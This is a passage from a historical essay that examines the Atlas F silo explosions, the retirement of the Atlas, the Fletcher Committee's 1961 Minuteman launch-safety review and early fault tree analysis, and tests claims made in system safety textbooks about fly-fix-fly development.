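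The last of the four silos, Altus site 6, had just been through the Red Heat modification program, meant to correct early shortcomings in the Atlas. On 14 May 1964, the contractor was checking the site before handing it back. Liquid oxygen leaked during loading, probably because two halves of a pipe connection did not line up, and a fire followed. The contractor had noticed the poor alignment during the modification work, but the records listed it as corrected. The fire sprays might have saved the silo if a water valve had opened.

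### What the explosions show about the silos

In the February and March accidents, precautions against fire caused explosions. Cutting off the circuit was a reasonable way to prevent sparks, and keeping the vent closed was reasonable given concerns about the air in the silo, but both were unsafe for the silo as a whole. This is good evidence for Leveson's view that serious accidents often start where one part of a system affects another. An analyst who had listed everything connected to the "nonessential" circuit would have had a fair chance of finding that problem on paper. Contaminated oxygen and a badly aligned pipe are more ordinary faults of supply and workmanship, which an analyst might have foreseen but been unable to prevent.

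The corrections also illustrate the weakness that safety engineers see in fly-fix-fly. The Air Force had four explosions in less than a year, each with a different reported cause. Testing the oxygen for contamination could not prevent a kerosene spill, nor could draining the kerosene line prevent a stuck elevator.

Some of the later remedies were broader. In recollections held by the Walker Air Force Base Museum, an airman says the base sent him into the silos for two weeks under "Project Jolly Well" to help scrub every surface by hand, because liquid oxygen dripping onto oil could explode. According to Kane, the Air Force also had crews use liquid nitrogen instead of liquid oxygen for the exercises, though he was not sure whether this change came after his own accident or the next one. Liquid nitrogen is also extremely cold but does not feed a fire, so the change removed the main hazard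 of the exercises rather than just one of its possible causes. The system safety specification ranked this kind of remedy highest, but the Air Force adopted it in response to losing missiles.

These findings are weak evidence about how engineers had developed the Atlas. The investigators examined fueling exercises in operational silos, and most of their findings concerned procedures, judgment and maintenance. The design faults at site 5 count against the silo's designers, but they don't show whether the designers relied on trial and error or analyzed the silo and missed something. Too little testing may even have contributed to the explosions. The exercise at site 1 was the first there since the contractor had handed the silo over, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

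The rehearsals also included work that a real launch would not. In wartime, the site 1 missile would have launched before anyone had to drain it. The leak at Altus and the stuck elevator at site 2 are more worrying signs of how the missile would have performed, because they happened during steps that every launch required.

### Checking the safety texts' figures

The figure of four explosions is right if it covers only operational silos. The AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Site Accidents At Operational Bases* lists the same four, and separately records two Atlas F accidents during test launches at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In one, on 3 April 1964, a stuck valve kept an engine from starting, and the missile fell over and exploded, according to the center's *Atlas Missile 3F*.

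Leveson's total of 71 missiles is about right. The Strategic Air Command had received 132 Atlas launchers by the end of 1962, according to the U.S. Space Force, but that includes the D and E versions as well as the F. For the F alone, the best clue is a table in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum that McNamara sent to President Johnson on 3 December 1964. It shows that the military services proposed keeping 68 Atlas missiles from 1967, by which time the Air Force had planned to retire the D and E. Adding the four that exploded gives 72. Leveson's 71 could be a count made after the first explosion, but that is a guess.

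The 18-month figure is also right. The National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM* dates the full Atlas force from December 1962, and the explosion at Altus came about 17 months later. "Less than two years" slightly understates the time in service, because the Air Force retired the Atlas in 1965, at least two years after the full force was in place. McNamara decided to retire it within two years, and whoever first worked out the two-year figure may have counted only to that decision.

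Leveson illustrates these numbers with three accidents from the Space Division handbook, but they fit the numbers badly. Simpson describes a brake failure at Vandenberg that almost exactly matches the elevator story, but the missile was a Titan I. The falling door that killed five people cannot belong to any of the four explosions, since none of them injured anyone. The third accident, a test that somebody continued in an oxygen-filled silo, may be one of the explosions at Walker, although Simpson does not mention a safety engineer who objected.

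### How McNamara came to retire the Atlas F

Officials were discussing the end of the Atlas long before any of the silos exploded. In the U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), planners counted the cost of Atlas and Titan among the factors in choosing their future mix of missiles. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked McNamara to delay any decision to phase out the Atlas for another year. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, apparently from 1961, he argued that the military had already spent most of the money and that the Soviets would have to aim weapons at the missiles. The U.S. Air Force now says in a public history that it judged the Atlas to be of limited use almost as soon as it fielded the missile, and that the liquid fuel system was the missile's largest shortcoming.

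The first firm retirement date was for the Titan I, which, like the Atlas F, used liquid oxygen and had to come out of its silo to launch. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, approved a plan on 24 May 1963 to retire it by the middle of 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *SM-68 Titan I* (1999). The first Atlas F exploded eight days later. By the end of that August, the Defense Department was planning to speed up the retirement of the Titan I and the Atlas E, according to a critique of its plans, published by the State Department.

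On 6 April 1964, after three of the four explosions, LeMay asked for missiles to be retired faster. His letter, the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Force Capability* (1964), recommended retiring the Atlas D, Atlas E and Titan I by the end of the year. He wanted the money and people for the B-47, an old bomber that he thought could put a weapon on target more cheaply than the Atlas E or Titan I. Retiring the three missiles would free about $240 million over five years, and the Atlas E and Titan I units alone accounted for nearly 6,800 positions. He also expected the three missiles to become easier to destroy as Soviet missiles became more accurate.

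But the head of the Air Force did not propose to retire the Atlas F, even though three of its silos had been destroyed in ten months. He suggested meeting future needs for the missile by converting Atlas E missiles at $100,000 each, which would be cheaper than building new ones. He also thought maintenance staff from the retired units could make the Atlas F and Titan II more reliable.

The Altus silo exploded on 14 May. Two days later, McNamara moved the Titan I's retirement forward by three years, to mid-1965. The timing is weak evidence that the explosion prompted his decision, because the Titan I was a different missile and LeMay had asked for its early retirement in April. According to Simpson, the Air Force still expected to keep the Atlas F for some time when the Senate held its hearings that summer.

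McNamara had changed this by 5 November, the date of his draft memorandum to Johnson. In the 3 December version, he recommended phasing out the Atlas E, Atlas F and Titan I by the end of the fiscal year in June 1965. The Air Force had already scheduled the Atlas D to be retired by then. He said these missiles were costly and hard to keep ready, and that retiring them would save about $515 million over five years. The United States would soon have 800 Minuteman missiles and 416 Polaris missiles on submarines. The services' proposals for 1965 included about 150 of the older missiles, but these would add fewer than 50 delivered warheads, so McNamara expected less than a third of them to get a warhead to its target.

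McNamara does not mention the explosions in either passage where he recommends the retirement. He refers Johnson to an appendix for more detailed reasons, so the omission does not prove that safety played no part. It does suggest that safety was not the argument he expected to persuade the president.

### How much safety mattered

If danger was the main reason for retiring the Atlas F, the retirement of the Atlas E and Titan I at the same time still needs explaining. Both had accidents too, but the Atlas E was stored on its side near the surface, which made fueling simpler, and the Air Force was preparing to retire the Titan I before it had lost an Atlas F in an operational silo. All three missiles used liquid oxygen, which made them slow to launch and expensive as well as dangerous.

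The Defense Department was willing to keep a dangerous missile if it was ready to fire, as the Titan II shows. Its propellants were highly toxic and often leaked, as Manning notes, yet McNamara planned to keep 54 of these missiles through 1970. They could sit fully fueled in their silos and launch from inside them. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had concluded that propellants of this kind had significant advantages over those in the Atlas and Titan I.

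In the February 1964 exercise, which went well enough to satisfy the inspectors, the Atlas F took 11 minutes from the start of the countdown to stand at the surface, where the silo no longer protected it. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs by the time McNamara circulated his draft, wrote in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that Minuteman was quicker to launch and harder to destroy. He agreed to retire the Atlas F on condition that McNamara did not cut the planned Minuteman force. But in late 1964 McNamara wanted to reduce that force from 1,200 missiles to 1,000 while also retiring the Atlas F. This fits poorly with Leveson's account that the Air Force hurried Minuteman into service to replace the Atlas F.

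Her point that corrections would have cost too much may be partly right. Scrubbing silos and preparing a missile for each exercise took a lot of labor, and some of what McNamara called difficult maintenance was safety work. But the Air Force had not refused to pay for modifications. Altus site 6 was the fourth silo at that base to complete Red Heat, and it exploded with the modifications already installed.

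Wheeler's third reason is the best evidence that the explosions affected the decision. He doubted that the test program could show the Atlas F to be reliable enough within a reasonable time before its planned retirement. The exercises that destroyed the four silos were supposed to help establish that reliability. The Strategic Air Command wanted two successful exercises in a row from every missile, and the silo that exploded in March had already failed seven. Every explosion made the exercises harder to justify, and without them the Air Force could not show that the missile worked.

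In January 1964, when only one Atlas F silo had exploded, Senator John Stennis ordered a review of the reliability of the long-range missiles. He was responding to public criticism from Senator Barry Goldwater, according to the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee (1964). Stennis's subcommittee later held the hearings on the explosions.

The timing is also consistent with safety being a factor. In April, LeMay wanted to keep the Atlas F. The fourth explosion and two days of hearings followed, and in November McNamara wanted to retire it. Simpson reports that some people at the time thought the accidents contributed to the early retirement, and they were probably right. Without the explosions, the Atlas F might have lasted a few more years. The secretary of the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs, except the Air Force's own chief, proposed keeping it until at least 1970. But the missile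 would still have been slow to launch and costly to run, in a force that was gaining hundreds of Minutemen.

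## Minuteman safety papers from 1960 to 1963

Minuteman used solid fuel, which eliminated the liquid oxygen loading that preceded every Atlas F silo explosion. But the missiles stood ready to fire at all times, and a few officers could launch fifty of them with coded signals over buried cables. If faulty equipment produced the right signals, it might launch missiles at the Soviet Union without an order from anyone. Engineers called this an inadvertent launch, and used "unauthorized launch" for cases in which people fire a missile without a valid order. The Defense Department was studying both dangers in 1961, two years before the first Atlas F exploded in an operational silo. Its papers are the best available test of the standard account's claims that missile losses led the Air Force to system safety (claim 2) and that Minuteman's engineers designed safety in from the start (claim 4).

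### The review of 1961

At first, officials mainly wanted more choice in how to use the missile. Each Minuteman had a single target, and officers could fire no fewer than a squadron of fifty. Defense Secretary McNamara wrote to the Air Force about "Minuteman Flexibility" on 15 April 1961 and about "Minuteman Flexibility and Safety" on 14 July. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, took up the subject that December and put safety first in the title. These titles come from the index to a file that also holds the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). They are thin evidence of what McNamara was thinking, but safety was a serious enough concern by 14 August that the missile's associate program director sent Boeing and other contractors a technical directive on preventing unauthorized launches.

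The study group became known as the Fletcher Committee, after its chairman, James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, RAND, Harvard, Caltech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Pentagon's research agency. The secretary of the Air Force gave them four tasks on 26 July:

1. Compare ways of making Minuteman more flexible without lowering its safety standards.
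2. Judge its safety against Directive 5030.15, the Defense Department's nuclear safety rules of 10 June 1960.
3. Judge whether that directive suited highly automated nuclear weapons.
4. Suggest how independent engineers should analyze the safety of the launch control system.

Two months later, the committee reported that Minuteman met the directive, apart from some worries about fire and intruders in the silos, but that the directive was inadequate for such a weapon. The directive's rules dealt mostly with people handling warheads, and only one of the four safety studies it required took place more than 90 days before a weapon entered service. In the last 90 days the Air Force could still change a procedure, but changing Minuteman's machinery might take three years because, under concurrency, factories were already building it.

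### What could go wrong

About 1,000 wires ran from each control center into the squadron's network, carrying codes for launching, testing and reporting faults. The committee compared the system to one big digital computer operating fifty missiles, and thought its possible failures were "almost impossible to analyze".

One worry was the mechanical decoder in each silo, which checked the last 18 bits of a launch command, a code with 262,144 possible combinations. If a power fault fed random signals to the decoder, it could test about ten combinations a second, and the committee's engineers calculated that it would probably hit the right one within 15 hours. Their arithmetic is sound, since 15 hours allows 540,000 random tries, which have about an 87 percent chance of including the right code. They suggested making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code, which would raise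 the average time to hit the right one to about half a year.

Another danger existed even when every part worked. An immediate launch required commands from two control centers. But if one center sent a launch command and another canceled it, the silos stayed primed, and a single command from a different center would then fire the missiles. Somebody had to visit every silo to reset it, and meanwhile the crews at some centers might not know that the silos were primed. The committee expected the officers to be "quite trigger happy" after such a scare and asked for an automatic reset.

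The committee also found that one maintenance worker, alone in a silo, could learn the launch codes from the decoder and, given enough time, fire the whole squadron. Its engineers rated Minuteman's protection against the accidental launch of a single missile as unsatisfactory, and its protection against the accidental launch of a squadron and against unauthorized launch as marginal.

The committee credited "specific and concerted design effort" with making failures of critical functions very rare. The Ballistic Systems Division had also set up a nuclear safety group and hired Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, to study how the system could fail. But the committee distrusted the resulting figures. The specification for one piece of equipment apparently allowed a failure probability of 1 in 10²⁵. The committee thought the engineers were far more likely to have overlooked the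 worst kind of failure, in which case the figure meant very little.

The committee's introduction contains an early version of the case against fly-fix-fly. The committee observed that the safety devices aboard ships preserve the history of naval accidents, but that the risks of missiles were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies". In the next sentence, it wrote that the real purpose of testing equipment should be to reveal the unexpected. It was sure that flight and system tests would turn up faults, including serious design errors that would force major changes. So the committee rejected learning from accidents with armed missiles but relied on learning from tests. Safety texts tend to call both practices fly-fix-fly.

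Tests could not prove that an unwanted launch would never happen. The engineers remarked that the only effective test would be 600 missiles standing ready across the north-central United States. They also noted that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when crews remove some of the safeguards. The first Atlas F explosion came twenty months later, during such an exercise.

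### A second lock

The committee's main recommendation was a launch enable system, a second lock on each missile, separate from the launch commands. Its first idea was to station one or more people in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut the power to the igniter and the silo door. The Ballistic Systems Division objected that this would double the missile's five-year operating cost. It also argued that engineers would take less care elsewhere if they could count on a person at the switch, but the committee regarded that as a matter of training.

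The designers settled on switches in the control centers. Each center would send a steady tone to its ten silos over a separate network, and the tone would hold a motor-driven safety switch in the safe position. To enable a missile, an officer would turn off its tone. A broken cable would also stop the tone and accidentally remove the lock. The designers accepted this because the opposite arrangement would have let one enemy explosion disable ten missiles by cutting the cables around a control center.

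The committee thought this system could go into the first group of Minuteman bases and that the Air Force could easily add it to missiles already in place. It was less hopeful about larger changes, which could take two years to test and approve, while new groups of bases were due to open every three months. The committee wrote that the division was cooperative about safety but had a schedule to keep and was reluctant to recommend changes.

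### "Two or three years ago"

In its closing suggestions, the committee remarked that the Air Force could have adopted all of these safety features "two or three years ago (when the system was conceived)". The committee was complaining about whom the Air Force had consulted. During the early design inspections, the Air Force had taken advice from the Strategic Air Command but not from the Defense Department or the president's science advisers, whose advice the committee thought would have been quite different. The committee argued that under concurrency it was essential to hear from everyone early. This complaint is narrower than the remark quoted alone, which seems to refute claim 4.

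Minuteman's designers had built in coded commands, a second control center's vote and a way of canceling a launch, so the passage doesn't show that they ignored safety. It does show that they designed these protections without some of the people most likely to ask about an accidental war, and that the Air Force had to add an important safeguard to a missile that had been flying since February. Claim 4 is true of only some features, because others were not there "from the start."

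The remark also supports the argument that safety engineers draw from the story, because if the missing features were foreseeable in 1958 or 1959, nobody needed an accident to discover them. The committee found the problems within two months by studying the design and questioning its designers.

### Bell Laboratories and the fault tree

The Air Force did add the second lock, which Bell Telephone Laboratories' *Launch Control Safety Study* of 15 September 1962 describes as part of "Block Change No. 1". Bell Laboratories and Western Electric belonged to the same telephone company, so this study probably grew out of the failure analysis that the Fletcher Committee had wanted the Air Force to continue and expand. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints the study's account of its method.

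That method was the fault tree. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits its invention to H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, and dates it to about 1961. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for its aircraft engineers, gives 1962.

The Bell engineers explained the idea with a household water heater. The unwanted event, a burst tank, requires the relief valve to fail AND the heat to stay on because the thermostat, the controller or the gas valve has failed. Any one of those three failures is enough to keep the heat on, so OR joins them. The order of the failures also matters. If the heat sticks on while the relief valve still works, the basement floods and the owner finds out, but if the relief valve has already failed, the tank bursts without warning.

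In the Minuteman study, the Bell engineers drew one branch for the equipment that ran the firing sequence, one for the equipment that processed commands, and one for the new second lock. The third branch consisted mostly of OR gates. Because the designers had set the lock to open whenever its signal failed, many different single faults could open it.

### Boeing's method

Boeing adapted the technique for a later version of the weapon system, WS-133B, whose contract required it. Boeing's plan for this work dates from 1963, though some pages are later. Its engineers were to estimate the probability of an inadvertent launch, find the faults that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections. They were to do the same for a "faulty launch", an authorized launch that landed an armed warhead outside its target area.

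They worked in this order:

1. Establish how the system operates.
2. Draw diagrams of how commands pass through it.
3. Draw the fault tree downwards from the unwanted launch, until they reach faults whose probability they can support with data.
4. Find the failure rates of the circuits and equipment.
5. Calculate the "safety constant", the probability of the unwanted launch over a stated period.
6. Investigate anything else that could disturb the sensitive parts, and its effect on the result.

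Seven contractors each analyzed their own equipment. Boeing combined the results, looked for problems at the interfaces between different companies' equipment, and met with the others every month. This improved on the Atlas and Titan projects as Leveson describes them.

For an inadvertent launch, Boeing's example had three main branches joined by OR:

- **A false start.** Faults in the command equipment begin the normal launch sequence, which then runs to its end.
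- **A false entry partway through.** Faults start the sequence at a later step, while other failures have already done the work of the steps it skipped.
- **Direct failures.** Random failures open the silo and ignite the first stage without starting the sequence.

A failure mattered in these branches only if it did its damage before anyone could correct it, or if the correction failed. The analysts therefore needed to know how long each fault would last. If normal maintenance detected and repaired a fault, they assumed it lasted 48 hours. If only a periodic test could find it, they used the time between tests, normally plus 48 hours for the repair.

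In this example, which uses invented numbers, a missile launches if two faults exist at the same time. In fault A, a circuit sends a false launch signal. In fault B, the safety switch is armed when it should be safe. On average, A occurs once in a million hours and B occurs twice. Monitors detect both faults, so each lasts 48 hours.

The launch can happen in two ways: A occurs while B is present, or B occurs while A is present. Adding the two gives Boeing's formula for an AND gate, where λ is how often a fault occurs per hour and τ is how many hours it lasts:

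λ(A and B) = λA × λB × (τA + τB) = 0.000001 × 0.000002 × (48 + 48) = 1.92 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Ten years is 87,600 hours and a squadron has 50 missiles, so the analyst multiplies the rate by 4.38 million. The result is 0.00084, or about 1 in 1,200.

| Invented case | Launches per missile-hour | Chance for a squadron in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both monitored | 1.92 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.084% |
| The same, OR a third fault that launches the missile by itself (1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour) | 2.92 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13% |
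| A and B, but only a six-monthly test can find B | 8.95 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9% |

The parts are as reliable in the last row as in the first, but the risk is about 47 times higher because B can go undetected for months. For this reason, the Bell engineers also drew a fault tree for the equipment that reported faults, although that equipment could not launch a missile.

Boeing warned in particular that if the same fault appears on both sides of an AND gate, multiplying the probabilities of the two sides makes the system look far too safe. Suppose one side needs A or B, the other needs A or C, and each fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplication gives 4 in a million. But A alone satisfies both sides, so the true figure is about 1 in 1,000, or 250 times higher. Boeing's engineers had to simplify the logic before multiplying, which could reveal that two apparently separate safeguards depended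 on one part.

### What the ground rules left out

The analysts used records of past part failures to predict accidents that had not yet happened. Boeing told them to take failure rates from its handbook of Minuteman electronic parts or from other contractors' equivalents. Its later guide says the best data come from the "operating histories of similar systems" with the same or similar components.

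Boeing also told them to assume that failures occur at random. The Fletcher Committee had warned against treating events as independent where people were involved, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Machine failures are also not independent when a fire or a bad batch of parts affects several machines together, and a fault tree can include such a shared cause only if the analyst has thought of it.

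The most restrictive rule was to start from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Boeing's definition of a fault also excluded human intervention. Under these rules, a plug connected backwards would not count, though the Air Force's Space Division later listed reversed plugs among the causes of launch failures. The rules would also exclude the order at one Atlas F silo to cut off a circuit that turned out to power the fire sprays. The squadron left primed by a canceled launch would not count either, because every part of it would be working as designed.

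Boeing's fault tree was therefore poorly suited to finding design errors, which is the purpose of system safety in the standard account. It could still expose a design in which one broken relay was enough to arm a missile, and Boeing wanted its analysts to recommend changes when they found such a weakness. Failure rates from service also include some failures caused by bad design in earlier equipment. But the calculation could miss a mistaken requirement or a dangerous combination of parts that all worked. The Fletcher Committee's method of reading the design and asking what could go wrong was better at finding such problems.

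The Bell engineers called their numbers "not sacred". Their model left out early defects and parts wearing out, and they expected it to be more useful for locating danger than for measuring it. Boeing was more confident in its later guide, writing that fault trees had let engineers remove many Minuteman hazards before accidents occurred and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the "safest" ICBM in its inventory. But Boeing was promoting the technique, and Minuteman would probably have been safer than a missile carrying liquid oxygen whichever method its engineers used.

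Fault trees also reached Minuteman late. Ericson dates their first major use, on the entire system, to 1964, more than a year after the Strategic Air Command received its first missiles. So engineers applied the best-known technique of system safety to the original Minuteman only as a check on a finished design. The case for safety analysis during development is stronger for the later version.

### The specification of 1962

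While this work on launch safety went on, the Ballistic Systems Division wrote a general safety specification for its missiles, BSD Exhibit 62-41. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the division published it in April 1962 and again in October, which fits the "62" in the exhibit's number. For that fall's Minuteman contract, the agency cites an "Exhibit 6282", which may be a separate document or a misprint.

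The exhibit required contractors to write a safety plan, analyze hazards systematically, and sort them into four classes, from safe to catastrophic. The Air Force had to approve their procedures. Other design requirements could take priority over safety. The exhibit applied only from the first design through installation and checkout. The fueling exercises that destroyed three of the four Atlas F silos took place after that stage, so the original exhibit would not have covered them even if the Air Force had applied it to the Atlas.

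Boeing's *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards, Minuteman* (1962) set out separate safety rules for the people installing Minuteman, covering hard hats, speed limits, oxygen levels and how far away a thunderstorm had to be before a crew could unload a missile. In June 1962, two months after the exhibit came out, the section headed "Program Plan" still contained only a note that it was to be added.

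The later specifications widened the exhibit's scope. MIL-S-38130 extended it beyond missiles, and a revision in June 1966 added modernization and retrofitting and called for a broad study of hazards before detailed design. MIL-STD-882 then covered a system's whole life. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), which replaced that standard, confirms its date as 15 July 1969. Under the 1977 version, contractors were to use safety data from earlier systems and base new requirements on past experience, so system safety still included learning from accidents.

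### Whether the explosions came first

| Date | Safety work | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1960 | Nuclear safety directive 5030.15 | |
| July 1960 | Missile division's system safety office | |
| 30 August 1961 | | Minuteman explodes at Cape Canaveral |
| 27 September 1961 | Fletcher Committee report | |
| April 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 | |
| 15 September 1962 | Bell Laboratories fault tree study | |
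| 1 June 1963 | | First Atlas F silo explosion |
| September 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | |
| February to May 1964 | | Three more Atlas F silo explosions |
| June 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | |
| 15 July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | |

The Atlas F silo explosions cannot have caused the new discipline. When they happened, the Air Force already had the safety office, the specification, a new method of analysis, and a contract that required safety work.

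Earlier missile failures could have strengthened the case for opening the safety office. The first three Thor launch attempts failed in 1957, and a nuclear-armed Bomarc, an air-defense missile, burned at an air base in New Jersey on 7 June 1960, only weeks before the office opened. To establish that any of these failures influenced the decision, a historian would need the Air Force's records of that decision. The Minuteman explosion at Cape Canaveral came four weeks before the Fletcher Committee reported, but after McNamara had asked for the review. General Dynamics Astronautics' *Missile 1F Investigation Report* (1962) concerns an Atlas test on 13 May 1962, too late to influence the first edition of the exhibit.

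The Fletcher Committee instead based its argument on what a single unwanted launch could do, though it also referred in general terms to the accident record of major weapons. That fear was older than the silo accidents. Air Defense Command's *Bomarc and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963* cites a RAND study of October 1958 on the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. People could worry about a mistaken launch without first seeing a missile explode, and they could not wait for the first such launch before acting. For launch safety, at least, the fear of a single launch explains the turn to analysis better than the loss of missiles does.

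The explosions may still have influenced the later rules. The 1966 revision, the first after all four explosions, extended safety work to retrofitting. The last Atlas F to explode stood in a silo that a contractor had just modified, though no document here connects that explosion to the retrofitting requirement.

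## How the missiles were developed and tested

While engineers at Bell Laboratories calculated how a Minuteman might launch by accident, others were test-launching Minutemen at Cape Canaveral to find their faults. Test flights are the main evidence for two of the six claims: that engineers developed the early missiles by fly-fix-fly (claim 1), and that the Air Force and its contractors then gave up trial and error (claim 5). The Atlas engineers did launch missiles, correct faults and launch again, but only after much calculation and ground testing. The Minuteman engineers did even more work on the ground and still lost missiles in flight.

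### How engineers tested the Atlas

A missile is lost on every test flight, whereas a pilot brings an aircraft back for engineers to examine. Each flight also cost about $1 million, so the Atlas engineers tried to learn what they could on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command and Control*, part of a 1964 history by the Air Force historian Ernest Schwiebert, describes how they decided to use the flights.

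The developers pictured the finished missile, took parts away until they had the simplest version that could leave the ground, and planned to put the parts back in stages. They didn't test the guidance, engines and other systems on separate vehicles because they had learned from other programs that some problems appeared only when the parts worked together. Starting with the complete missile would have delayed the first flight until every part was ready. It would also have made a failure hard to trace among more than 10,000 major parts, especially if the flight lasted only a few seconds.

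Cleary (1991), in *The 6555th*, an official history of the Air Force's test unit at Cape Canaveral, gives the schedule and the results.

| Series | What flew | Planned | Flown from Cape Canaveral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Booster and small steering engines, dummy nose cone | 7, June to December 1957 | 8, June 1957 to June 1958 |
| B | Added the main sustaining engine and working guidance | 3, January to March 1958 | 10, July 1958 to February 1959 |
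| C | Better guidance, longer range, a nose cone close to the final one | 18, April to November 1958 | 6, December 1958 to August 1959 |
| D | Prototype of the operational missile | 24, December 1958 to July 1959 | 13, April to December 1959, and more later |

Engineers began ground tests of Atlas engines and components in June 1956, a year before the first flight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of Cleary's history. That August, Convair, the missile's maker, delivered a test missile to Sycamore Canyon in California, where crews could fire the engines with the missile fastened to a stand.

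The first Atlas to fly lost thrust about 24 seconds into its flight on 11 June 1957 and looped through the air until a safety officer destroyed it. A faulty oxygen regulator caused the second to lose power, and the third, on 17 December, was a complete success. Cleary writes that engineers could usually find the exact cause of a failure in the flight data and correct it before the next launch, if necessary with major changes at the factory. They judged a flight by how much of the planned data it produced, so a flight that ended in an explosion could still count as a success.

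This was a cycle of flying and fixing, and ground tests could not have replaced all of it. The Martin Company began firing Titans on stands in Denver in March 1958, and the first four flights the next year went well. On 14 August 1959, the explosive bolts that held the fifth missile to its pad went off too early. A cable produced a "no-go" signal as the missile rose, the controls automatically shut down the engines, and the missile fell back and exploded. Ground tests would probably have missed this fault because the missile stays on its stand throughout.

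But engineers solved reentry, one of the hardest problems, in a very different way. The heat of returning from space destroys a warhead unless its nose cone protects it. Allen Donovan and Edward Doll had both worked at Ramo-Wooldridge, which directed the technical work for the Air Force. They called reentry the most difficult new problem when they spoke to the journalist J. S. Butz for *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (1964).

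David Stumpf, a retired biochemist who has written technical histories of Titan II and Minuteman, describes the research in a special issue of the Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025). In 1951 H. Julian Allen and A. J. Eggers, of a government aeronautics laboratory, began calculating how different shapes would heat up. They found that a blunt nose would push a shock wave ahead of it and leave most of the heat in the air, while a pointed one would take in enough heat to destroy it. Researchers then tested small models in wind tunnels, in tubes that produced brief bursts of very hot gas, and in guns that fired them at more than 25,000 feet per second, roughly the speed of a returning ICBM warhead. According to Donovan and Doll, the engineers needed flight data only on the conditions in which smooth airflow over the nose turned turbulent. A small research rocket, the X-17, supplied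 those data.

Claim 1 is therefore only partly true. The Atlas engineers made a serious effort to find faults before flight, so fly-fix-fly is a poor name for the whole program. It describes the flight tests much better, especially for faults in how parts interacted. Leveson writes that such faults went unnoticed until it was too late. The planners expected these faults but relied on flights to reveal them, and a systematic search on paper might have found some sooner. The flights were also meant to show whether the missile worked, so they could only by chance reveal a danger to the people who would later maintain it.

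### Concurrency and late corrections

Engineers usually finished developing a weapon before factories produced it in quantity and the armed services received it. According to the Space and Missile Systems Center, earlier programs had overlapped these steps, but the Atlas program did so on a larger scale than any of them.

By October 1954, Schriever's division had a calendar of dates by which it had to settle each part of the design. The nose cone plan that Schwiebert describes called for a reentry test vehicle to fly in January 1956 and for engineers to settle the design for the fully guided missile that September. That left eight months to learn from the first flights. The managers kept revising these dates, but each group still designed its part to fit others that did not exist yet.

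A late correction to one part could therefore require changes to others. Butz gives the example of a turbopump, which feeds fuel to an engine. If it vibrated more than its specification allowed, it could force major changes in the engines, the structure and other systems, including the warhead. The division set up a Configuration Control Board to carry each change through the rest of the missile. The historian Jacob Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020), explains that Schriever also hired a separate company for each major subsystem of the Atlas and Titan as insurance against a contractor's failure. That protected the schedule if a company did bad work, but it did not make changing a finished missile any cheaper.

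The Air Force was building launch sites in Wyoming and Nebraska months before the Atlas D, the first operational version, had been shown to work. The first three Atlas Ds exploded on 14 April, 18 May and 6 June 1959. The next two flew well, and the Air Force accepted the missile on 1 September. Eight Atlas missiles of all types flew from the Cape in the first half of that year, and only two were highly successful. Cleary reports that the failures delayed the missile's entry into service by just 60 days.

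Testing went on long after that. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 7*, a later part of Cleary's history, counts 18 more Atlas D test launches from the Cape between January 1960 and March 1961. The Atlas F first flew in August 1961. Its guidance failed in one test that December, and its engine pumps failed in another eight days later. A third missile exploded in April 1962. The last of the Atlas F's ten test flights from the Cape was on 6 December 1962, the month the full Atlas force was in place. If those final flights revealed a fault, the Air Force would have to correct it in missiles already in their silos.

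Test flights could not reveal every important fault. The Atlas F took off from an open pad at Cape Canaveral, so its flights there did not test the elevators and fueling equipment in the silos, where four of the missiles later exploded.

The best reason for calling the Atlas a fly-fix-fly missile is concurrency, which meant that the Air Force put the missile into service before it had finished testing it. Launching prototypes over the ocean to find their faults was reasonable, but the Air Force then discovered some faults at bases, with crews nearby, that it should have found on a test range.

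In return, the Air Force expected to get its missiles sooner. Butz notes that the first Atlas squadron was ready in little more than five years, while the committee that recommended the program had expected six to eight. Concurrency may not have been the reason. *The mythography of military R&D* (1966), from RAND, the Air Force's main research contractor, described how unreal accounts of events become widely accepted and then turn into rules. One of its examples was the belief that concurrency, with intensive management, could greatly speed up development. The missile programs had thus produced a disputed success story before safety textbooks began to draw lessons from them.

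### Minuteman on the ground and in flight

The Air Force awarded contracts for Minuteman's three rocket motors in mid-1958. Thiokol took 27 months to develop the first stage, which had to be larger than any solid-fuel motor yet built, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole* (1962). The Air Force planned to test the guidance system on a rocket sled in New Mexico.

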